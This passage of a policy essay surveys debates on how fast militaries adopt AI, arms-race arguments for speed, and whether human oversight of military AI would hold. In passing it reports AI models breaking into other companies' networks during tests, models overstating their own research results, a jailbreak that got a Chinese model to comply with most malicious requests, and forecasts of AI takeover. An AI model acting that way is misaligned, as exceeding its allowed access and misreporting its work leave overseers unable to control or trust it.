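Scharre's view has shifted since the interview. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, published in March 2026, he still expects the change to unfold over decades. But he now says that as people hand over more tasks to AI, they will be unable to supervise everything it does and will have to trust it. In April he wrote that the age of AI warfare "is already here" and that militaries would adopt AI agents over the next few years. By then, American forces were using AI to combine intelligence in the Iran war, which is close to a use he had said only months earlier was 15 to 20 years away. He does not withdraw his estimate for machine-speed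 war in either article.

Scharre's explanation of why militaries adopt AI slowly is also open to objection. In March he blamed bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, and called it a fallacy that ethical caution was holding AI back. A determined government can cut bureaucracy without solving any of the problems that make AI unsafe. Much of the delay may also occur only once. Building the networks, data feeds and habits that let a headquarters use AI could take ten years, but after that a new model might need little more than a software update. Slow adoption would then delay the first systems much more than the stronger ones that followed.

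### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument about slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In their view, inventing AI methods, building useful applications and getting people to adopt them each happen on a separate timescale. They expect people and organisations to keep control throughout, with directing and checking AI becoming a growing share of human work.

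For armed forces, this means a laboratory breakthrough changes little until engineers have built something for soldiers to use, and officers have changed training, doctrine and the chain of command around it. People would have many chances to notice and fix faults along the way. The claim that militaries delegate to AI faster than they learn to check it would then be wrong, because they would learn to check it as part of adopting it.

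Both men have since qualified the argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the trend, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation to study the prospects of recursive self-improvement and the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. They also say that institutions need serious reform, and that aligning AI is only one of several defences, of which resilience is the most neglected.

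The qualification matters because an intelligence explosion is the discontinuity that many people on the other side expect. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether AI research will become self-accelerating, and partly about whether institutions would still set the pace if it did.

In reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, denies that advanced AI would spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, and that people could manage the risks by controlling AI without aligning it. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish points out that the United States and China in this scenario set up special economic zones free of some of the obstacles on which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies. A scenario cannot show that governments would do this,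 but this one does identify a weakness in comparisons between AI and electricity, because nobody sped up the spread of electricity for fear that a rival would use it to win a war within a few years.

Another critic, oliviahelens, accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Slow early adoption would be expected on either view, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Evidence that the time between invention and military use was shrinking with each generation of AI would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, but they would look right if that time stayed the same while the models became much more capable.

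### Ordinary errors by weak systems

A third group of critics thinks that the danger is already serious and that talk of superintelligence hides it. In late summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at more than 10%. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that nobody clearly explained how a language model would do this. Biddle compares the break-ins to a guided missile veering off course, which is alarming but requires no bad intentions.

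CNN reported that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had written with a language model. The analyst had used an unreliable tool under human supervision, and no AI had escaped or resisted shutdown. Biddle considered this a more credible route to catastrophe than anything the laboratories had described.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two long-standing critics of language models, similarly argued in The Guardian that policymakers focus on hypothetical superintelligence and overlook unreliable AI in high-stakes work, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) adds a motive, arguing that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons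 while technology executives grow rich.

Some people make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In simulated crises run by King's College London, language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons on its own distracts from more realistic threats. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told The Intercept that there was a danger of "Skynet-like outcomes even without a Skynet-style takeover", referring to the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Toh also said that models were already pushing militaries toward nuclear escalation. The simulations do not show this, because officers might ignore a model's advice.

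This argument is stronger for being based on a real incident, but its claim about distraction is harder to support. Biddle and Lennard describe where public attention went in September 2026, but that does not show that the Pentagon would have checked its intelligence reports more carefully if people had talked less about superintelligence. Biddle's own route to extinction would still have required the Americans to seize the ship, China to respond with force, and the fighting to turn nuclear. Scharre's doubts about accidental war apply here as much as to drones.

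For people who fear loss of control, the ship is an early example of the problem. An organisation that acts on a weak system's report is unlikely to become stricter when the system improves. Suppose a poor tool gets 5% of its reports wrong and analysts catch nine errors in ten, so that 0.5% of all reports mislead someone. A better tool gets only 0.5% wrong, but the analysts stop checking, so the share of misleading reports stays the same. If the headquarters now produces ten times as many reports, it acts on ten times as many errors. The analysts have also lost the habit of checking, which would have let them notice a system misleading them on purpose.

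Some precautions would help with both dangers, such as independent checks on any AI report that could lead to the use of force. But requiring analysts to confirm a ship's cargo from a second source would not protect against a superintelligence that can deceive both sources. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that policymakers should prepare for the worst outcomes even if they are unsure whether AGI is possible.

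The ship incident is also hard to reconcile with the argument that commanders distrust unreliable tools. If they were as sceptical as Scharre's interview suggests, forces should not have moved on a language model's report before someone had checked it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, treats the incident as a warning against taking too much reassurance from having a human in the loop.

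## The case that falling behind is the greater danger

People who want the United States to move faster on AI argue that a rival with better AI, or with equal AI and fewer scruples, would do more harm than haste would. They seldom deny that AI makes mistakes, or even that its makers could lose control of it. Some are thinking about superintelligence and others about more ordinary military systems, and one can accept either argument without the other.

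### A lead to spend on safety

The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, which would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear-armed state. James Fearon denies this.

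Aschenbrenner also thinks a large lead matters for safety. Once AI starts improving itself, developers will have to control systems smarter than they are, and nobody yet knows how. They might need to stop for six months, or move much of their computing power to alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop.

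Aschenbrenner considers a treaty a fanciful alternative. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by breaking the treaty with a secret crash programme. He therefore thinks the United States should offer China a deal only once the United States is clearly winning. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

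China might refuse an offer, since Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to terms that leave it permanently in second place. China might also act before any offer came. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that China could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, because states will want to disable a rival's computing clusters before its lead becomes permanent. A two-year lead leaves time for safety work, but China might decide during those two years that it has to act.

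### Whether anyone would spend it

By October 2025 Aschenbrenner was running a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts in May 2026 and found that those about computing and energy had held up better than those about politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected tighter security, but Washington had loosened its export controls. This weakens the argument, because a two-year lead depends on political decisions as well as research.

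Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argued that tighter export controls and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic said that a neck-and-neck race discourages safety work and that talks with China go best from a position of strength. If the lead is only several months, a six-month pause could use up most of it.

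In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, Semafor reported. By September he wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But he wanted democracies to slow down only by as much time as they were ahead, Bauschard notes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a full pause, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

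Anthropic's slowdown proposal was close to what Aschenbrenner had said a lead was for, but others who feared falling behind attacked it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump against it. Thiessen (2026), in the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, quoted Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argued that a country could catch up in missiles by building more of them but might never catch up in AI, because better AI builds better AI. If Brose is right, the reason for wanting a lead is also a reason to fear giving any of it up, so it is hard to say when a lead would ever be large enough to risk slowing down.

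Commercial pressure also discourages companies from using the American lead to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Several companies share the American lead, and one that pauses alone will lose customers to another American company long before it loses anything to China. Amodei partly accepts this. He proposes that companies in democracies agree on limits, which he says would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though this is the company's own account.

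A better reason to think that the United States could slow down without losing its lead is its computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and regards this, more than a research lead of a few months, as its real advantage. The country would keep its chips during a pause in research. The advantage could still shrink if export controls failed, or matter less if China pooled its chips while American companies did not. But if Parrack is right, the United States also has less reason to fear falling behind.

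### Slow armies and unrestrained enemies

The military version of the argument does not depend on superintelligence. In the essay *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that the United States should lead in "empowered military AI", their term for systems that make lethal or other high-stakes decisions on their own under great uncertainty.

Like Bob Work, Hill and Gerras worry about speed. Officers who had to approve each decision would become a bottleneck and take risky shortcuts to keep up. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall thought people could watch what the AI was doing, but would lose if they tried to intervene.

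CNAS (2023) offers some evidence from air combat. An AI agent built by Heron Systems beat a fighter pilot in simulated dogfights, partly by firing head-on, a tactic that nobody had programmed and that pilot training bans because of the risk of collision. But a dogfight lasts minutes and has a clear winner, so an AI can practise it over and over. A military campaign provides far less to learn from, and headquarters usually has time to check a plan.

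Hill and Gerras argue that American restraint would not stop other countries from pursuing military AI. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, so machines can fill roles for which they will lack soldiers. Their leaders also have to worry about coups, which an automated force is less likely to stage, and they fear that the United States will develop military AI first. They say that moral objections have a "dismal record" of preventing terrible weapons, and that governments do better at regulating weapons once both sides have them. Hill and Gerras want arms control for military AI, but think the United States will have little influence over it without military AI of its own.

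History partly supports this case. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing a treaty banning them in 1972. The United States remained secure, though, because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Arms control has a poor record, but there are exceptions, such as the 1995 agreement to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Armies could easily do without these lasers, however, and few commanders would say the same of AI if it reliably won battles.

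Hill and Gerras propose a test in which AI systems would have to beat the best human experts in simulated battles. The military would give up on such systems only after honest efforts had failed for a long time, perhaps decades. In an earlier essay in the same series, Gerras and Hill question the assumption that officers have better judgment than AI. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman held that expert intuition is trustworthy when the environment is predictable and the expert gets repeated practice and quick, clear feedback. War seldom provides any of these conditions.

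The same point counts against an AI trained for war. It can fight a million simulated battles, but the simulator is built on assumptions about how the enemy will behave, so an AI that beats every officer there may not do so in a real war. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) ask whether a commander would stake thousands of lives on a plan that seems wrong given their training and experience. If the AI could not explain such a plan, the commander would have little besides the AI's test results to judge it by.

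### Protect, promote, prepare

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, accepts the danger of losing control more openly than Hill and Gerras do. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech to AI researchers and officials, says that the United States is in two races and must not confuse them. It should win the contest with China for economic and military power. The race to AGI, however, can only be "survived", because nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. His plan has three parts:

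- Protect: tighten export controls, deter attacks on American AI projects, and fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project.
- Promote: remove the bureaucratic barriers that keep AI from soldiers and intelligence officers, and supply American AI to allies.
- Prepare: run classified tests for loss of control, seek a "grand bargain" with China, and plan for nationalising AI development if it threatens the constitutional order.

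Beall wants diplomacy with China now, while Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States had nearly won the race. Beall's approach avoids asking China to sign an agreement after a defeat, but it requires China to believe that a country trying to dominate it militarily wants to stop short of AGI.

The two races are also hard to separate in practice because the same companies, chips and models serve both. An export control that slows Chinese military AI also slows Chinese work on AGI, and Beijing cannot know which effect was intended. Military contracts bring AI companies money and political support, which help them build the next model.

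### Getting through the uncertain years sooner

Sarah Kreps favours speed to shorten the uncertain wait for AGI, rather than to win a race. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, she compares that wait to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba without understanding each other's intentions. She thinks AGI could then steady relations by simulating how a blockade or a round of sanctions would look to the other side, and that rivals could run separate systems that shared some assumptions and formats.

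Kreps assumes that governments can see some of each other's progress, such as test results and the size of training runs, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Halving a 20-year wait would remove ten years of uncertainty, but halving the two-year wait that Brundage forecast in 2025 would remove only one year and take that year away from safety work. Racing states also have reasons to hide what they can do. Kreps concedes that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up when its rival does not, and the volume's editors ask whether competition would make openness less likely even after AGI arrives.

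The precedent also fits her argument poorly, because the crises she lists all happened after the atomic bomb existed, while governments were still working out what it had changed. AGI might begin a similar period rather than end one.

### Finding faults early

Another argument for speed is that early use exposes faults while they are still easy to fix. Kreps wants militaries to test AI soon and write procedures for its known failures, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute, cites the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Pilots reported that early versions had poor range and performed badly at altitude, and engineers responded by fitting a better engine.

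This should work for faults that users can see. A pilot knows when an aircraft will not climb, but a staff may never learn that its AI rejected a better plan. An exercise would also miss a fault that appears only when the stakes are high. Learning from real operations may be dangerous too. The false report about the Chinese ship revealed a weakness in how analysts used AI, but only after American forces had prepared to act against a nuclear power. If each new model reaches the forces within 30 days of its release, as Hegseth wants, officers will keep learning the faults of models they are about to replace.

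Lavelle's main proposal is less risky. He expects AGI to produce designs faster than anyone can build or test them, so he wants the United States to invest now in factories, laboratories, test ranges and satellite links. Most of this would prepare a military for AGI without letting AI decide anything. The satellite links need more care because Lavelle would use them to connect every military platform to distant data centres, which would also give a faulty or hostile AI more systems to reach.

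### The less careful rival

Many people who favour speed take loss of control seriously and see it as a reason to hurry. If somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, they want the more careful side to build it first. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei predicts that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent.

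Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, gives some evidence for this. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. These tests measure protection against misuse, and a model that refuses to help a criminal may still disobey its developers. American models have a poor record of obeying their developers too, as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models showed.

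A rival that kept control of its AI could also be dangerous. Aschenbrenner points out that dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Robots programmed to obey would remove that check and could make a dictatorship permanent. This helps explain why some people would risk losing control of AI to prevent such a dictatorship. But Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the same robots would tempt any government that had them.

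The argument about a careless rival also assumes that winning stops the rival from building its own system. Suppose the American project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control and the Chinese project has a 30% chance. If only the first project to finish matters, an American victory lowers the risk from 30% to 10%. If China finishes a year later, the chance that at least one project ends in loss of control is 37%, assuming the two risks are independent. To get the 10% figure, the United States would have to use its lead to stop the Chinese project or make it safer, by force or by agreement.

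## How quickly new AI reaches military command

The three views disagree first about timing, because an AGI cannot take command of military forces while it stays in a laboratory. The timing depends on how fast the best AI improves and how fast armed forces adopt it. Both speeds increased in 2026, but the evidence of faster AI progress is stronger than the evidence that commanders now make decisions differently.

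### Forecasts and AI-led research

Experts have come to expect AGI sooner. In a 2022 survey that Sean Lavelle cited for the Modern War Institute, 20% of AI experts expected human-level AI by 2032. The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey the year before. Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that by November 2026 some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

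That month many forecasters revised their predicted dates after a report from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several of the revisions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.

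These are the views of a few prominent people, and forecasters who change their minds attract more attention. Mowshowitz notes that there are many sceptics. The direction in which forecasts have moved deserves more trust than any of the dates. Even Scharre, who expects war to change slowly, told 80,000 Hours that things he would once have guessed for 2040 were already happening.

Forecasts have shortened partly because AI has begun to do AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

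The research group Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

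Both findings can be right, because AI can lead a quarter of the work without being close to replacing the people who do the rest. If AI finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last and hardest parts, which probably include inventing new methods. However, AI's share rose from under 1% to 26% in only six months, so a test of older models is weak evidence about next year's.

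It is unclear when a military would feel the effects of rapid AI progress. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* questions the idea that AGI will arrive at a single moment and immediately solve problems nobody could solve before. AI might simply keep improving, and the history of military innovation suggests that a technical breakthrough does not mean governments have adopted the technology.

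### From order to use

In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Department of War to become an "AI-first" force. He set a target of fielding new models within 30 days of public release and set up seven projects, some of them for office work. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years", and Ender's Foundry to speed up AI simulations of combat. Agent Network, which covers AI agents for planning and strikes, is the project closest to command. Hegseth also ordered a budget review of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI.

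Practice may not keep up with the memo. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that the memo was the department's third AI strategy in about four years, and that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the department's research chief, has emphasised that the department historically under-deployed AI.

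The department's own chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok went live almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude off the portal. The wait for ChatGPT included months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). The approval covers only unclassified work, such as logistics documents and travel forms.

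The nine months is not quite comparable with Hegseth's 30-day target, because adding a new supplier means negotiating a contract and checking the company's systems for the first time. Updating a model from an approved supplier should take less time. A fairer test of the target will be how long the next versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok take to appear on the portal.

### Many users, few of them commanders

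By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, gave these figures at a conference (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). He said that only about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. A day after Harper's report, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure from a senior official. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than in its whole history, so the officials must have counted differently or used figures from different dates.

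Most of this is office work, whichever number is right. The department introduced the portal for back-office and similar tasks. Commanders plan operations on secret and top-secret networks, and Mazol described spreading frontier models across those networks as future work for the department.

The Maven Smart System is closer to command because it is used in targeting. Its users doubled from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). That is only about 3% of the department's personnel. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

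The department is also making Maven harder to give up. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to turn it into a program of record, a formal programme with its own place in the budget. Croxton reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Replacing those systems may matter more than the number of users, because a headquarters cannot easily go back to tools it has retired.

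The war with Iran was Maven's largest test. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference where Mazol spoke that the system had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. It is unclear from the total how much AI contributed, because a large air force with good intelligence would have hit many of those targets anyway. Stanley and Mazol also had a reason to praise the system, because the department was asking Congress to pay for more computing power.

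US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, has given a more detailed account. When the war began in February, it put data scientists on the floor of its operations centre beside the officers running the war effort. Officers brought them problems, and the data scientists had 24 hours to produce a first working tool. The command's AI chief, Ryan Samuelson, said they built about 33 apps in two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

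One of the tools read incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect the command, such as cables about restrictions on access to a base or flights over a country. Another was for the commander, General Randall Reed, who could ask each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours and get a summary of movements and late arrivals in about 15 seconds. A team of four or five people used to spend hours preparing that summary.

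Reed's summary is a case of new AI reaching a senior commander within days. The AI made no decisions, but it shaped what the general knew when making them. Conditions also favoured the AI, because a transport command has good records of its own aircraft and cargo, and someone can check whether a flight was late. An AI that estimated an enemy's intentions would have neither good records to work from nor an easy way for someone to check its answers.

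### A new command for autonomous weapons

Changing an organisation takes longer than building an app. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is due to start work late in 2027 and will promote autonomous and robotic systems across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*).

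Each service will set up its own component, Myers and Tucker reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). An Army memo of 1 October ordered that a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command be created, according to Scanlon's *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Two months after Hegseth's announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the joint Autonomous Warfare Command, Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

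The new headquarters is meant to bring military drone operations together and, despite its name, would not put AI in charge of anyone. It could still speed up adoption by weakening one of the obstacles Scharre described, officers' attachment to their existing professions, though that effect would take years to appear. Officers in the new command would have careers that depend on drones that fly themselves, which Air Force pilots had little reason to welcome.

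### The thin evidence from China

The Chinese military does not seem to have published user numbers like those for GenAI.mil and Maven, so the best evidence on its adoption of AI is indirect. Scharre, who also reported Chinese officers' doubts about AI, told 80,000 Hours that China can move faster in many ways because its government faces less public argument, but that it is unclear which country has the advantage in adoption.

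A lack of good models is unlikely to hold China back. Lavelle points out that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, nearly matched the performance of OpenAI's flagship model at the time. In his memo, Hegseth nonetheless treats the United States as already ahead of its adversaries in bringing AI into its forces. That may be true, but growth in American use cannot show it without similar figures for those adversaries.

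### Is the American military five to ten years behind?

Scharre's estimate of a five- to ten-year lag dates from October 2025, before Hegseth's memo and the war with Iran. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) announced the interview on 17 December, just after GenAI.mil opened.

The estimate was about right for image recognition. The breakthrough came in 2012, the Pentagon started Project Maven five years later, and the Marine Corps made the resulting system available to all its commands only in 2026. The estimate is too long for language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil about three years later. GPT-4 reached the top-secret cloud in 18 months. Claude was helping to identify targets in Iran less than three years after its first public release.

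Scharre could reply that a military can have access to a model without using it well. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, he gives the example of aircraft carriers. Britain led in inventing carrier aviation, but bureaucratic and cultural squabbles between the world wars let Japan and the United States overtake it. By that standard, a staff that uses a new model to write the same reports faster may still be years behind. The evidence from 2026 therefore refutes Scharre's estimate for access to language models, but not for the way American forces fight.

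The adoption lag determines how much a military benefits from a lead in AI models. The table compares different adoption lags with Scharre's estimate that American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The nine-month row uses the wait for ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil as a rough example.

| Adoption lag | 6-month lead as a share of the lag | 12-month lead as a share of the lag |
|---|---|---|
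| 10 years | 5% | 10% |
| 5 years | 10% | 20% |
| 18 months (GPT-4 in the top-secret cloud) | 33% | 67% |
| 9 months (ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil) | 67% | 133% |
| 3 months | 200% | 400% |

When a country's lead in AI models is short compared with the time its military takes to adopt them, a rival can easily make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Suppose one country's models are 12 months ahead but its military takes five years to adopt them. A rival that takes four years will have equally good AI in its forces. If the leading country's military takes only three months, a rival that adopts its own models on the day of their release will still be nine months behind.

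If two militaries take equally long to adopt new models, a 12-month lead in models keeps the leader's forces 12 months ahead, however long adoption takes. A long adoption lag makes that lead less important because the two sides' adoption times can differ greatly. Scharre's point that a year's advantage means little to a military that is five years behind therefore holds, unless its rival is just as slow.

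A shorter lag also ties the race to adopt AI to the race to develop AGI. While a military is slow to adopt AI, its government can strengthen it more by fixing procurement than by hurrying AI companies. Once adoption is fast, the leading company's new systems soon reach the forces, so the government has more reason to press that company to hurry. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027, it would reach headquarters at the end of 2032 with a five-year lag, or in early 2028 with a three-month lag. With the three-month lag, officers would have almost no time to learn its faults before relying on it.

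### What can speed up and what cannot

Software can spread in months or days because copying it costs almost nothing. This includes software for summarising intelligence, scheduling transport, drafting plans and finding weaknesses in computer networks. Scharre gives the example of an army spotting a target in a satellite image and sending the target's position to an artillery unit. That took hours when he spoke, and he thought automation might reduce it to minutes.

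An official can approve a new model in 30 days, but a shortage of chips on secret networks could still keep most officers from using it. Mazol said that the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, so it wants secure, government-owned centres. Stanley told the conference, "We don't have the capacity." Lavelle adds that AI needs current information from the field, which many units cannot send because they lack satellite links.

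Ships and aircraft have much firmer limits on how quickly they can improve. Lavelle describes how scientists confirm the principle behind a new weapon, engineers design and build a prototype, testers try it out, and a factory produces it. AGI could shorten the design work to weeks, but the design would still need wind tunnel tests and the assembly line would still need physical retooling. Scharre notes that aircraft engines improve only gradually. A new destroyer takes years to build and then serves for decades, so even a perfect design would change the fleet slowly.

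Drones fall somewhere in between. Scharre estimated that Ukraine's front lines had about 10,000 drones in use, each needing its own operator. Better software might let one person launch a hundred at once, and an update could quickly bring that ability to existing drones if their hardware could run it. Someone would still have to build and deliver the extra drones. Lavelle wants the military to buy cheaper weapons with shorter lives, partly so it can replace them with better designs sooner.

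Faster software can also expose shortages elsewhere. If AI finds targets faster than factories can make missiles, a military will soon have more targets than it can strike. After praising the pace of strikes on Iran, Stanley asked whether American supply chains could support that kind of fighting for months or years.

Limits on how fast military equipment can be built give less protection against loss of control than they may seem to. A headquarters works mainly with information, so it can start using an AI planner without waiting for new ships, and existing ships can carry out the plan. AI could take over much of the planning for conventional forces during the decades that factories and shipyards might need to build a robot army.

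### Signs of change at the level of command

The number of people using AI doesn't show how much commanders rely on it. In his memo, Hegseth asks for measures of use and of effect on missions, but a count of users doesn't distinguish someone filling in a travel form from someone writing a campaign plan. The Pentagon has had trouble measuring progress in this field before. Its joint command-and-control programme aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department develop a framework to measure the programme's progress (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

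One useful measure would be the time between a model's public release and its regular use on secret networks. If that time fell from 18 months to one or two, most of the technical delay would be gone. The measure would not show whether officers used the model for planning or only for summaries.

Agent Network is a better test of how quickly new AI reaches military command. Its first demonstration was due by July 2026, but a demonstration can succeed with a prepared problem and a few enthusiastic officers. A large exercise in which units carried out a plan written mainly by AI would be stronger evidence, especially if the opposing side were free to surprise them. Use in a real campaign would be stronger still.

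The surest sign that AI had reached military command would be human staffs no longer writing their own plans to compare with the AI's, even if a general still signed every order. Outsiders might notice smaller planning staffs, or staff colleges teaching officers to review plans instead of writing them.

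## Whether human oversight of military AI would hold

Once a military headquarters uses AI, safety depends on whether the people there can catch its mistakes and overrule it. They need time to think, information that does not come from the AI, the competence to judge its proposals, and the authority to refuse them. An expert with ten seconds to decide can do little more than agree. The same is true of an officer who has a whole afternoon but only the AI's own summary to go on.

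### Petrov and the Patriot crews

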